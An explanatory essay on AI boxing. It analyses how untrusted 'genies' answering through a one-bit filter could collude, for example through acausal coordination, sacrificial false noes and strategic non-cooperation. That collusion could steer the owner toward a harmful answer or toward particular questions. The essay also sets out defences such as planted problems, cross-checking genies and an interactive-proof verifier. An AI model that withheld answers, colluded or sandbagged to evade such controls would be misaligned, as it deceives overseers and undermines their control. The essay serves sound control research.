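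The arithmetic supports the staples AI. If the paperclip AI considers odd and even equally likely, it can expect an average of 5 × 10⁹ paperclips if it keeps control and 5 × 10¹⁹ under the agreement. Once it knows that the digit is odd, however, honouring the agreement means giving up all 10¹⁰ paperclips it could have made.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that the AI must choose its decision procedure before it has the resources to compute the digit. If it considers odd and even equally likely then, it will probably choose a procedure that keeps the agreement even after seeing a proof that the digit is unfavorable to it.

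Whether a theorem has a proof of a given length is also a mathematical fact that a genie doesn't know until it has searched. Suppose it thinks it has a 1% chance of finding a solution, and R + P = 11. Once it has a solution, withholding it lowers the genie's payoff by 11. Before the search, a policy of withholding any solution lowers its expected payoff by only 0.11, because it will probably not find one. Even a small benefit could outweigh that loss, and it might come from other genies that follow the same policy without communicating.

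Impossible questions therefore reduce what a genie expects to lose by adopting such a policy. A genie that has already failed has no influence, but the prospect of failure can affect what a successful genie does. This depends on the genie keeping to its policy after it finds a solution. A genie that reconsiders at that point considers only the loss of 11, and will submit the solution unless withholding it still offers something worth more.

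### A milder outcome for failure

Another commenter, apophenia, asked Christiano whether the genie was allowed to fail and, if so, how the owner could tell when its "no" was a lie. Apophenia's concern was that a genie that could safely lie could choose which bit to send. Any gentler treatment of failure has to deal with this problem.

One possibility is to punish an invalid file more severely than silence. A genie that submits nothing suffers P, while one that submits an invalid file suffers a larger harm F. The owner sees "no" in both cases. The filter must carry out the punishment itself, out of the owner's sight, because otherwise the owner could tell the two cases apart and the genie could send a third signal by choosing between them.

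As with guessing in an exam, submitting an invalid file then pays only if its chance of being accepted is greater than

(F − P)/(R + F).

A genie with a solution still submits it when R + P is greater than W, its gain from withholding. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | R | P | F | A solution is worth submitting if W is below | An invalid file pays if its chance of success is above |
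|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction for every failure | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0% |
| Something worse than destruction for invalid files | 1 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 89% |
| No punishment for silence | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| No punishment for silence, and a larger reward | 11 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

Jack's proposal, in the second row, does well on both counts, but it requires a punishment ten times as bad as destruction. Christiano's story allows no such punishment, because release is the best fate a genie can have and destruction is the worst. The owner therefore has to make P smaller instead of making F larger.

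Economic theory gives some support for this. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study a setting where authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them at different rates. They conclude that expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The filter also inspects every file the same way, and an honest failure does no harm, so leaving it unpunished seems reasonable.

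However, a silent genie may be withholding a solution, which can do a great deal of harm. Removing the punishment reduces the incentive to submit a solution from 11 to 1, as the third row shows. The owner can restore the incentive with a larger reward, but that also makes a successful attack more attractive. The fourth row is still much better than the first, where any chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile.

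The same thresholds apply to a sincere genie that is unsure whether its proof is valid. In the third row, it would stay silent unless at least 91% sure, so the owner would lose some good proofs. This matters less for formal proofs than for most questions, because a genie that knows the checking program can run it on its own proof before submitting.

A neutral outcome is harder to arrange for Christiano's AI with two buttons, which cares only about which one is pressed first. If a genie gives no answer and the owner presses neither button, either one could still be pressed first later. A genie could then withhold a solution in the hope that an escaped AI would later press the reward button, which is the kind of bargain the goal was meant to rule out.

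The owner could instead respond to silence at random. The filter presses the reward button for a valid proof and the punishment button for an invalid file. After a silence, it presses the reward button with probability q and the punishment button otherwise. Suppose the reward is worth 1 to the genie and the punishment 0. A genie without a solution then attacks the checker only if its chance of success is greater than q. A genie with a solution submits it if W, the benefit of withholding it, is less than 1 − q. With q = 0.9, an attack must be more than 90% likely to work, but a genie with a solution will withhold it for a benefit of just over 0.1. A high q therefore works only if the AI's goal keeps W close to zero.

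### Asking questions that are likely to get a yes

The owner can also reduce the number of failures by choosing easier questions, though not to zero, because a verdict that is certain in advance tells the owner nothing. If a question gets a yes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information per verdict is greatest at p = 1/2, where each verdict gives one bit and half the genies fail. If the owner does not follow up each no with a question about the other half, a 1,000-bit proof then takes about 1,000 questions, and about 500 genies fail.

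To make a yes more likely, the owner can list the remaining candidates in dictionary order and ask for a proof among the first seven-eighths of them. If the earliest proof is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the chance of a yes is 7/8, and each verdict gives about 0.54 bits. The owner needs about 1,840 questions, but only 230 genies fail. With a 99% chance of a yes, the owner needs about 12,400 questions and about 124 genies fail. The filter only has to compare the file with a cut-off string. A genie that is likely to succeed also has more reason to search for a proof than to look for bugs.

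The drawback is that a single genie that withholds a proof can shift the result much further than it could by hiding one bit, because a no in the seven-eighths version leaves only the last eighth of the candidates. The owner could ask a second genie before accepting a no, but when the no is true, the second genie also fails. That raises the number of failures to about 460, almost as many as with even odds.

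## Genies that withhold answers they have

A genie that has a solution but submits nothing produces a false no. A single false no loses the owner one answer, but if several genies withhold solutions on well-chosen questions, they decide which solution the owner ends up with, which the one-bit filter was supposed to prevent.

### How two false noes choose the answer

In the earlier example of 4-bit messages, the valid solutions are 0110, 1011 and 1101, and honest genies lead the owner to 0110. Genies might instead want the owner to get 1101, perhaps because it contains a threat.

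| Question | Solutions that would pass | What the genie does | Verdict | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0?" | 0110 | withholds it | no (false) | 1 |
| "10?" | 1011 | withholds it | no (false) | 11 |
| "110?" | 1101 | submits it | yes | 110 |
| "1100?" | none | has nothing to submit | no (true) | 1101 |

The owner has destroyed three genies, two of which could have earned their release. Christiano's extra questions don't expose them. If the owner follows each no with a question about the other half, "1?", "11?" and "1101?" all get truthful yeses. Every bit of 1101 then rests on a certificate the filter has checked, and the verdicts are the same as if 1101 were the only solution.

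A genie has to sacrifice itself only when some solution fits its question but the target does not. Steering the owner to 1011 would therefore require one genie to sacrifice itself, and steering the owner to 0110 would require none.

In long proofs, a few sacrifices give the genies many proofs to choose from. Suppose that valid proofs exist for every possible combination of the first 1,000 bits. Honest genies produce one that starts with a thousand 0s. Each false no turns one of those 0s into a 1, at a position the genies choose. Two false noes are enough to reach about 500,000 different proofs, and ten are enough for about 2.7 × 10²³. By sacrificing ten of the thousands of genies that the method uses, the genies can freely choose about 78 bits, or nearly ten characters of text.

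The genies must also agree on a target without meeting. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt suggested that each genie could commit to something canonical, such as the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message to humanity. Such a target is a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. Another commenter, Alexei, thought that sufficiently similar AIs might all converge on the most unfriendly output.

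Later genies get some help from the questions. A genie that receives "10?" and knows that 0110 is valid can infer that an earlier genie withheld it, because otherwise the owner would be asking "00?". The genie then knows that the plan is already under way.

### Steering the random constraints

The faster method picks a solution by adding random constraints until only one solution is left. In the earlier example, the first constraint (an odd number of 1s in positions 1 and 3) leaves 0110 and 1101, and the second (an even number of 1s in positions 1 and 2) leaves only 1101. Honest genies would deliver 1101. Suppose that this time the genies want 0110.

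1. The owner asks for a solution that meets both constraints. The genie has 1101 and withholds it, so the owner concludes that two constraints are too many.
2. The owner asks for two different files that meet the first constraint. The genie has both and withholds them, so the owner concludes that only one file can pass.
3. The owner sets the filter to let that file out. The last genie chooses 0110 over 1101, and the owner releases it.

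This again requires two genies to give false noes. With longer messages, however, the last genie can have far more solutions to choose from. Suppose the messages have 1,024 bits and there are 2⁷⁰⁰ valid ones. The owner begins the binary search by asking for a solution that meets the first 512 constraints. About 2¹⁸⁸ solutions do, but the genie withholds them all. Genies truthfully answer yes to the next nine questions, about 256, 384, 448 and so on up to 511 constraints, and the owner concludes that 511 is the limit. Even if the owner adds three more constraints as a precaution, about 2¹⁸⁶ solutions remain. If another genie then falsely answers no to the question about two different files, the last genie can choose any of these solutions and so send a message of about 23 characters.

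A false no early in a binary search does so much damage because it rules out half the range at once. The prefix method is slower, but each false no changes only one bit. Christiano's reduction from trillions of questions to about 80 makes each answer more useful to both the owner and a dishonest genie.

### Would a genie give up its release?

Both plans need some genies to accept destruction when they could have gone free. Yudkowsky thought they might. In his comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he argued that the genies could all predict that they were in similar situations and coordinate acausally, meaning that they would act together without communicating because each predicts how the others reason. They would not need similar goals, as long as each could do better by coordinating.

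According to the wiki entry *Acausal trade*, the idea came out of a debate about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, treats the other's choice as fixed. Defecting then always gets the player more, so two such players both defect and get 1 each.

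The reasoning changes if the players think alike. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld takes up the view that a player should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory leads to a similar conclusion, because its agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every process that reasons the way it does.

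jimrandomh replied that the genies are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Prisoners who both cooperate do better than prisoners who both defect. If withholding counts as cooperating with the other genies, and submitting a solution counts as defecting, each genie prefers the outcome where everybody defects, because then it goes free. However alike the genies are, they have no better joint outcome to coordinate on.

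According to this reply, these genies cannot do better by coordinating. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which applied only to genies that can. In terms of the earlier condition, R + P > W, similar reasoning can make a common plan possible, but the plan must still give each genie more than it loses.

Christiano made the same argument and added that isolation was irrelevant. He kept the genies away from the world so that they could not exploit its weaknesses, but he would have let them talk to each other freely. He admitted that a genie that withholds a solution helps later genies, but he could not see why it would do so. He asked how a paperclip maximizer could justify giving up ten paperclips so that an agent with different goals could save ten lives. He wondered whether anyone could prove anything about what a rational agent will do if rational agents might make such sacrifices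 for any other agent.

A commenter named nshepperd described a plan that would benefit all the genies, which want different things, such as paperclips, staples, buckets or spoons. Under this plan, they submit a proof only if it contains a message that leads humans to build an unboxed AI that serves a compromise between all their goals. The genie that likes spoons gets far fewer than it would if it ruled alone, but it gets some.

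Suppose there are 1,000 genies and the escaped AI could make 10²⁰ objects, so each genie's share is 10¹⁷. The owner offers the spoon genie a million spoons for a yes and none for a no. The common plan is better for that genie if the plan has more than a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of working. Each genie only compares, by its own standard, what the plan offers with what the owner offers, so nobody has to weigh paperclips against spoons or lives.

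Christiano agreed that this would be an exploit, and that a scheme that allowed it would be "manifestly" insecure. He replied that he needed genies that value human generosity now more than world domination later.

The genies would still have to settle on the terms of the compromise. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies this problem for agents in distant parts of a large universe. These agents cannot affect each other, but each can take its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate. He models the problem as bargaining with incomplete information, since the agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Genies in separate boxes face the same uncertainty. If half expect equal shares and half expect shares in proportion to ability, they may aim for different proofs and sacrifice themselves for nothing.

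### One decision or many?

Nesov thought it was a mistake to consider the genies one at a time, because their separate actions should be treated as the result of a single decision. In his words, "there is no 'saving themselves', there is only optimization of utility". Losing two genies is then simply part of the plan, like sacrificing two pieces in chess. He added that using many genies gives the owner only a bigger threat, which the owner could also make when asking a single question.

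jimrandomh answered that the genies share a utility function only in the sense that two selfish people do. By assumption, each genie cares about what happens to that particular genie. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, because what it refers to depends on who has it, like the word "I". A chess player's pieces have no such goals, so the comparison fails if Christiano can build genies that do.

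The two-button design needs this kind of goal. If all the genies cared about which button in a single shared pair was pressed first, the first verdict would decide the outcome for all of them, and later genies would have no incentive to answer. The owner therefore has to give each genie its own pair of buttons and a goal that refers only to that pair.

If the genies instead care about something in the world, such as the total number of paperclips, Nesov is right, and no unusual decision theory is needed. A commenter named Perplexed compared such genies to a bee, which stings even though stinging kills it. A paperclip maximizer has no special interest in its own survival, and by falsely answering no, it helps cause the escape that produces the paperclips.

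jsteinhardt asked Christiano why he needed a box at all, if the best fate for a genie did not require leaving it. One answer is that the genie's concern for its own fate restrains it only while that fate is undecided. A genie that is certain to be released, or certain to be destroyed, can act on its next preference, which is to destroy humanity.

The table sets out what genies with a solution would do under different assumptions.

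| What the genie cares about | If it decides by what its own action causes | If it treats similar genies' choices as linked to its own |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own reward, settled for good at the verdict | submits | submits |
| The total amount of one thing that all the genies want | withholds, if it expects the others to play their part | withholds, if the joint plan is worth the cost |
| Different things for different genies | usually submits, since the last genie has no reason to share | withholds, if its share of a compromise is large enough |

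Under these assumptions, the genies' goals matter more than their decision theory. Christiano's argument requires every genie to be in the first row, while Yudkowsky and Nesov's requires only enough genies in the other two rows to cover the questions that matter.

### Winners and losers

The first row seems safe because a genie that has found a solution can no longer gain from the others' cooperation. Christiano made this argument in his answer to jsteinhardt, writing that "by the time they have to make a choice they can gain nothing". Wei Dai objected that the genies might choose earlier, before any of them knows whether it will find a proof.

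A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai's puzzle about a paperclip AI and a staples AI, called the AI in control the winner and the other AI the loser. While neither knows the digit of pi that decides which of them wins, both gain from agreeing to swap universes. But a winner that knows the digit can only keep its 10¹⁰ paperclips or get nothing, and the loser can't offer it anything.

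The commenter found this disturbing because learning the digit makes both parties expect less, whichever way it turns out, whereas information that an agent is free to ignore normally cannot hurt it. After changing position more than once, the commenter admitted being confused about the right decision, and Dai wrote that he was similarly confused.

Another commenter argued that the winner should honour the agreement, because an AI that chose its decision procedure before it could compute the digit would have chosen one that honours it.

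The main reply was that a digit of pi, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out differently. If the digit is odd, the world in which the AI would have benefited from the agreement is impossible and perhaps deserves no weight. Dai was also unsure how far to take the idea, and asked what deal an agent would have made if it had not known that 1 + 1 = 2.

Among the genies, the winners are those that can find a solution and the losers are those that can't. Before searching, a genie that is unlikely to find a solution expects to lose little by adopting a policy of withholding any it finds, so even a small benefit could be enough to persuade it to do so.

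The benefit still has to be something the genie values. An escaped AI that appears a year later can't help a genie that cares only about which of its own buttons is pressed first, because the owner has already pressed one by then. Dai's argument therefore also needs some way for a winner's sacrifice to improve another genie's own fate.

The commenter cousin_it suggested one. He and Dai had been discussing "nightmare scenarios" of AI escape that autumn, in which an AI takes seriously a very wide range of worlds it might be in. Such an AI might reason from its own program that humans run many AIs in boxes, or that distant aliens have built a helpful AI, and conspire with minds it has never encountered. An escaped AI might also simulate genies, as in Christiano's paperclip example, so a genie that can't tell whether it is a simulation has something to gain from an escape. Another commenter thought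 that only an AI with infinite memory and time could learn so much from its source code, and that such an AI was a bad guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano changed his mind in stages. He first added a note to the post saying that his proof of the genies' honesty had a gap, and compared it to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both always adds $1,000. Yet players who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000.

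Christiano argued that a genie with a solution gets a better result by submitting it, whatever the other genies do. The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same form. But he believed a rational AI would take only the opaque box, so he could not consistently rely on this form of argument. He still thought the genies' honesty was one of the easiest facts about rational agents that anyone could hope to prove.

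The second note and his 2012 reply to Dai went further. He told Dai, "I've learned much since writing this post. This scheme doesn't work." He also said that the original problem was too vague to be a real challenge, but that the same difficulties arise with "halting oracles or other well-defined magic". A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which no real computer can do. Its powers are exactly defined, unlike those of a genie that is just very clever.

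He therefore gave up the claim that a genie's preference for release guarantees that it will submit a solution. The claim that the genies have "exactly zero influence" over the reconstructed answer depends on this guarantee, so it fails too. He did not say genies would certainly collude, and he could not have proved it, since he had no general method for predicting what rational agents do. A yes from the filter still means that a valid solution exists, because that depends on the checker, not on anyone's motives.

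He also kept working on the problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a September 2013 attempt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to solve a variant of Dai's puzzle. Its author credits Christiano with many of the ideas and says the group eventually found one that seemed to work.

### Silence that steers the next question

The collusion described so far changes which solution an owner gets to a given question, but an AI can also influence which questions the owner asks. It can withhold some answers so that the owner turns to other questions, leading the owner toward a plan that suits the AI. Simon Fischer, who wrote *How to safely use an optimizer*, calls this strategic non-cooperation and considers it a potentially fatal obstacle to using such systems.

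Suppose a laboratory has ideas for ten new machines and asks for a design for each, using a program to check that each design meets its specification. The genies could design all ten, but they withhold nine of the designs. The laboratory concludes that those nine ideas are infeasible and builds the tenth machine. The genies lose nine of their group, but they get to choose which of the ten machines is built, a choice worth about 3.3 bits.

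The genies don't need to tamper with the tenth design. Christiano warned that the owner may be in trouble if a typical solution to the problem is dangerous, and gave the example of a world where almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity. A perfectly random solution is then as harmful as one the genies chose, so they only have to make sure that the owner asks for one.

Each silence carries at most one bit, so 8,000 questions carry about a kilobyte. Fischer thought the danger could be considerably greater if people were tricked into asking many more questions or relaxing the safety conditions on the answers. But the genies would need to coordinate extremely well. Each time they withhold an answer, they must predict whether humans could find it some other way, with or without the help of other AIs, since finding it would reveal that the genies had withheld it.

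### Limiting what a false no can do

jsteinhardt proposed two defences in 2010. One was to ask only questions with a unique answer. For example, the owner could ask for the smaller prime factor of 8,051, which is 83. No other answer passes the check, so the genies can hide 83 but can't replace it. If a genie withholds it during a prefix search that has already had a yes, both halves of the range get a no. The owner then knows that some genie withheld the answer or failed to find it again.

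Most useful questions have many valid answers, since a proof, a drug or a program can take many forms. The owner can define a unique answer by asking for the first valid one in dictionary order, but then has to confirm that no valid answer comes before it. That claim is a "no" answer without a certificate, and one way to check it is an interactive proof, in which the AI answers a verifier's random questions. Uniqueness also doesn't prevent strategic non-cooperation, because a genie can withhold a unique answer as easily as any other.

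jsteinhardt's other defence was to give the genies conflicting goals. If two genies' interests are exactly opposed, whatever one gains from a steered answer, the other loses. No plan can then leave both of them better off than honesty does. The conflict has to be complete, however. Genies that want paperclips and genies that want spoons merely have different goals, and nshepperd's compromise would suit them both.

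Even complete opposition leaves some room for steering, because the genies on one side can cooperate among themselves. Suppose one side wants 1101, the other wants to prevent it, and the owner alternates between them. The first genie withholds 0110. The second, from the other side, receives "10?" and submits 1011. The owner ends up with neither the 1101 that one side wanted nor the 0110 that honest genies would have produced. The owner must also build two kinds of AI with exactly opposite goals, which is at least as hard as building one with a reliable goal.

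Another option, which Fischer suggested, is to commit in advance to a strategy that specifies the next question for every possible series of answers. The genies can then affect only which path the owner takes. With ten questions, there are at most 1,024 paths, and a careful owner could examine the end of each one before creating the first genie, but with 80 questions there are about 10²⁴, far too many to examine. The owner must also know what to do after every possible discovery before making any of them, which Fischer acknowledged could be a severe handicap.

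jimrandomh had a related precaution in mind when he added a condition to his defence of the scheme. The owner should commit to running the procedure to the end, whatever the owner predicts that the genies will do. He wasn't sure that this was necessary, but it closed off some tricky possibilities. An owner who might stop halfway gives the genies another outcome to influence.

Asking all the questions at once also helps a little, because a genie can no longer infer from its question that an earlier genie has made a sacrifice. This matters most for genies that would join a plan under way but wouldn't start one. It does not affect genies that can predict each other without such evidence.

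### Exposing a false no

The owner can plant problems whose solutions they already know. Hard problems of this kind are easy to make by starting from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. A genie that fails on a planted problem either withheld the solution or could not find it.

The chance of catching the genies depends on how often they withhold answers. In the earlier example, two false noes in 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.2%, would be enough to reach half a million different proofs. If the genies withheld at the same rate on planted problems, 100 planted problems would give about an 18% chance of catching at least one false no. A 95% chance would take about 1,500.

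These figures assume that an honest genie never fails. If honest genies miss 5% of the planted problems, the owner has to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.2%. The owner would then need more than 90,000 problems to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The genies also have no reason to withhold at random. They gain nothing by withholding an answer that has no further consequences, so a perfect score on planted problems of that kind is weak evidence that they will answer questions that matter.

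An auditor could instead keep the task the same and change only the consequences of success. Suppose an AI writes pairs of essays, one for a contest where winning would lead to something it dislikes and one with nothing at stake, and a judge picks the better essay in each pair. If the consequences made no difference, the judge would pick the contest essay 50% of the time. Suppose the judge picks it only 40% of the time. A single loss for the contest essay is very weak evidence of underperformance, since it is only 1.2 times as likely from an AI that underperforms this much as from one that doesn't. The auditor would need roughly 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

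Even then, the auditor would have found lower performance without knowing why. A gap of ten percentage points is also far larger than the 0.2% that would be enough to steer a proof.

An owner who wants to check a no can put the same question to a second genie. If the second genie submits a valid solution, the first must have withheld one or missed it. The second genie already has a reason to submit one, since a yes earns its release, and the owner can add a bonus E for overturning a no. With the bonus, the genie submits its solution if R + P + E is greater than W. With R = 1, P = 10 and E = 9, the plan has to offer it more than 20 to keep it silent, compared with 11 without the bonus.

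The bonus must not be too large, however. If the genies care about their combined rewards, the first can withhold a solution so that the second collects the bonus. Together they get R + E − P, compared with R if the first had answered. Withholding gives them more whenever E is greater than P, so in this example the owner should keep the bonus below 10.

How much protection the second genie gives depends on how independent it is. Suppose each genie joins the plan with probability 1/2. If their decisions are independent, a false no survives ten more genies about once in 1,000 times. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, it always survives, however many the owner asks. Acausal coordination depends on this similarity, which also makes the extra genies useless as witnesses. The owner should therefore choose a second genie that differs as much as possible from the first, preferably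 one with the opposite goal, which gains twice by exposing the lie. The owner then has to use at least one more genie for every true no.

Finally, Fischer proposed that the owner stop running any AI suspected of withholding answers, or modify it until it cooperates. To identify such AIs, he would give different systems problems of different estimated difficulty and look for any that solved hard problems but failed easier ones. He did not think this was completely safe unless people could reliably predict how hard a question is, and for an unsolved problem they usually can't.

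A weak test also gives little assurance about the systems that pass. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI withholds answers, and gives it the 100 planted problems, which would expose an AI that does so 18% of the time. If the AI solves them all, the chance that it withholds answers falls only to about 8%.

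## Letting the AI prove that the answer is no

A genie can prove a yes by submitting a solution, but Christiano's filter gives it no way to prove a no. If genies could prove both, the owner could reward every proven answer and would only have to worry about genies that do not answer.

### Why a no is harder to prove

The owner's questions belong to NP, so every yes has a certificate. Some of them also belong to a related class, coNP, in which every no has a certificate. For example, if the owner asks whether 8,051 has a prime factor below 80, a genie can prove that the answer is no by submitting 83 × 97. The checker confirms that both numbers are prime and that their product is 8,051. Every number has only one prime factorization, so 8,051 has no prime factor below 80.

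Nobody knows a short certificate for most of the "no" answers in Christiano's scheme. "No 1,000-bit proof of this theorem begins with 0" covers 2⁹⁹⁹ strings, and the obvious way to prove it is to find an error in each. If every "no" of this kind had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, though nobody has proved it.

### Proof by questioning

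An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a conversation. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's random questions. In the yes-or-no design, the genie would be the prover and a program inside the filter would be the verifier.

Suppose the question is whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the labels on the points. The certificate for a yes is the relabelling that turns one network into the other, but nobody knows a short certificate for every no. The verifier can still test a no by secretly picking one of the networks at random, shuffling its labels, and asking the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess. A prover that falsely claims the networks differ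 therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

The verifier's random choices are essential. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out all its answers in advance, and those answers would be an ordinary certificate.

*Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, dates the result about networks to 1987. Other work that year suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than certificates. Three breakthroughs came within a month at the end of 1989. The last, by Adi Shamir on 26 December, settled exactly how powerful interactive proofs are.

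Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE) is that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of every true yes, but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false yes. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the question), however long it takes.

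Checking every possible proof of a given length takes an enormous amount of time but little memory, because a program can erase each candidate before trying the next. The program can also reverse its final answer, so both "there is such a proof" and "there is no such proof" are in PSPACE. Every true "no" in Christiano's scheme therefore has an interactive proof.

### The sum-check protocol on a small formula

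The main tool behind the theorem is the sum-check protocol, which turns a question about logic into a question about arithmetic. For example, no setting of the variables makes the formula "x₁ and not x₁ and x₂" true, and the prover has to prove this.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "and" becomes multiplication, so the formula turns into the polynomial

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₁)x₂.

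This equals 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all four settings is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

The protocol uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The only numbers are then 0 to 6, and −6 is the same as 1.

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, writing X for it, and adds up f over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. It sends the result, X(1 − X).
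2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum. Both are 0, so they do.
3. The verifier picks a random number, 3, and substitutes it for X. This gives 3 × (1 − 3) = −6, which is 1. The prover must now show that f(3, 0) + f(3, 1) = 1.
4. The prover leaves x₂ open and sends f(3, Y), which is Y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, as they should.
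5. The verifier picks 5, and the polynomial Y gives 5. The prover's claim is now that f(3, 5) = 5.
6. The verifier calculates f(3, 5) directly. It is 3 × (1 − 3) × 5 = −30, and adding 35 gives 5. The verifier accepts.

The verifier never tried the four settings. This saves no work with two variables, but with 1,000 variables the verifier goes through 1,000 short rounds and evaluates f once, instead of trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings.

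### Why a false claim usually fails

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the formula has exactly one solution. It can't send X(1 − X), because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 instead of 1. It has to send a different polynomial, and one of its best options is 3X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 2 modulo 7. These add up to 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

The false polynomial and the true one agree at X = 2 and X = 3. They can't agree anywhere else, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks 2 or 3, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. The lie would have succeeded with the picks 3 and 5 from the example.

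If the verifier picks 4 instead, the false polynomial gives 4 and the true one gives 2. The prover then has to defend another false claim with a polynomial of degree at most 1, which can agree with the true one at only one of the seven points. The best possible liar therefore succeeds with probability 2/7 + (5/7 × 1/7) = 19/49, or about 39%.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that a false claim passes with probability at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest degree of any variable, and |F| is the number of values the verifier can pick from. That gives 4/7 here. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, adds up the degrees of the separate variables and gets a tighter limit of 3/7. Either way, the remedy is a much larger prime than 7. With a 128-bit prime, as MIT suggests, the limit for this formula falls below one in 10³⁷.

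A small prime can also make the protocol miss solutions. A formula with exactly seven solutions has a sum of 0 modulo 7, so the protocol would treat it as having none. A formula with n variables has at most 2ⁿ solutions, so *Lecture Notes 22* avoids this problem by choosing a prime between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹. For 1,000 variables, the prime has about 300 digits. If the formula consists of 4,000 clauses with three variables each, the degrees add up to at most 12,000, and a lie succeeds with probability at most about 10⁻²⁹⁷.

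To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol must also handle statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂", which describe games in which one player answers the other's moves. Each "for every" becomes a multiplication that can double the polynomial's degree, so the polynomial can eventually become too long to send. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, the protocol can keep the degree low by replacing higher powers of a variable with the variable itself. It adds extra rounds in which the verifier checks each replacement.

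### Fischer's IP-Oracle

In 2022 Simon Fischer proposed putting a verifier of this kind inside the box. He called this design an IP-Oracle, and a system that can prove only a yes, like Christiano's, an NP-Oracle. The genie and the verifier exchange all their messages inside the box, and the owner learns only whether the genie proved a yes, a no, or neither.

Apart from a tiny chance of lying successfully, the genie can only give the one correct answer or none. In the earlier example, genies began steering the owner to 1101 by withholding 0110. With an IP-Oracle, silence doesn't count as a no. Since 0110 exists, no genie can prove that nothing begins with 0, so if one stays silent, the owner asks another. The first genie to answer has to say yes, however many stayed silent before it.

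The owner can therefore ask for the first solution in dictionary order and be confident that no earlier one exists. The faster method with random constraints also becomes safer, because a genie can prove that only one file passes the filter. Fischer pointed out that recovering a solution requires only proofs of coNP claims, so the owner doesn't need the full power of PSPACE.

The filter has to keep its random numbers secret until they are needed. A genie that knew the verifier would pick 3 could send 3X + 6 and succeed every time. The verifier is simple, since it mostly adds, multiplies and compares, but the owner also needs a correct program to turn the question into a polynomial. An error in that program could let a genie prove the wrong statement.

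### Rewarding a true no

The owner can now reward an honest no, because the filter can confirm it.

| What the genie does | Christiano's filter | IP-Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Proves that a solution exists | Shows yes; owner releases it | Shows yes; owner releases it |
| Has no solution, and could prove that none exists | Shows no; owner destroys it | Shows no; owner releases it |
| Could prove the answer but stays silent | Shows no; owner destroys it | Shows no answer; owner destroys it |
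| Cannot prove either answer | Shows no; owner destroys it | Shows no answer; owner destroys it |

In Christiano's slow search for a proof of 10,000,000 bits, about 15 million genies fail. If each of them could prove that its answer is no, the owner could release them all. They would also have less reason to attack the verifier, because they would lose that release if the attack failed. If a genie can prove the true answer with probability s, it gains from attacking only when the attack's chance of success is greater than s.

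A genie can still refuse to answer, so the condition R + P > W still matters. Genies can no longer choose among the solutions to a question, but they can still influence which questions the owner asks next by refusing to answer some of them.

### The cost of proving a no

The prover has to do far more work than the verifier. In the first round of the sum-check protocol, the prover adds up values over every setting of all the variables but one. For a formula with 100 variables, a prover without a shortcut needs around 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ evaluations over the whole protocol. A computer that did 10¹⁸ evaluations a second would take about 40,000 years.

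Being clever may not help a genie much in proving that the answer is no. It might find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis through insight, without searching all possible proofs. But to prove that no proof begins with 0, the sum-check protocol requires it to compute sums that count solutions, and computer scientists believe counting solutions is harder than finding one.

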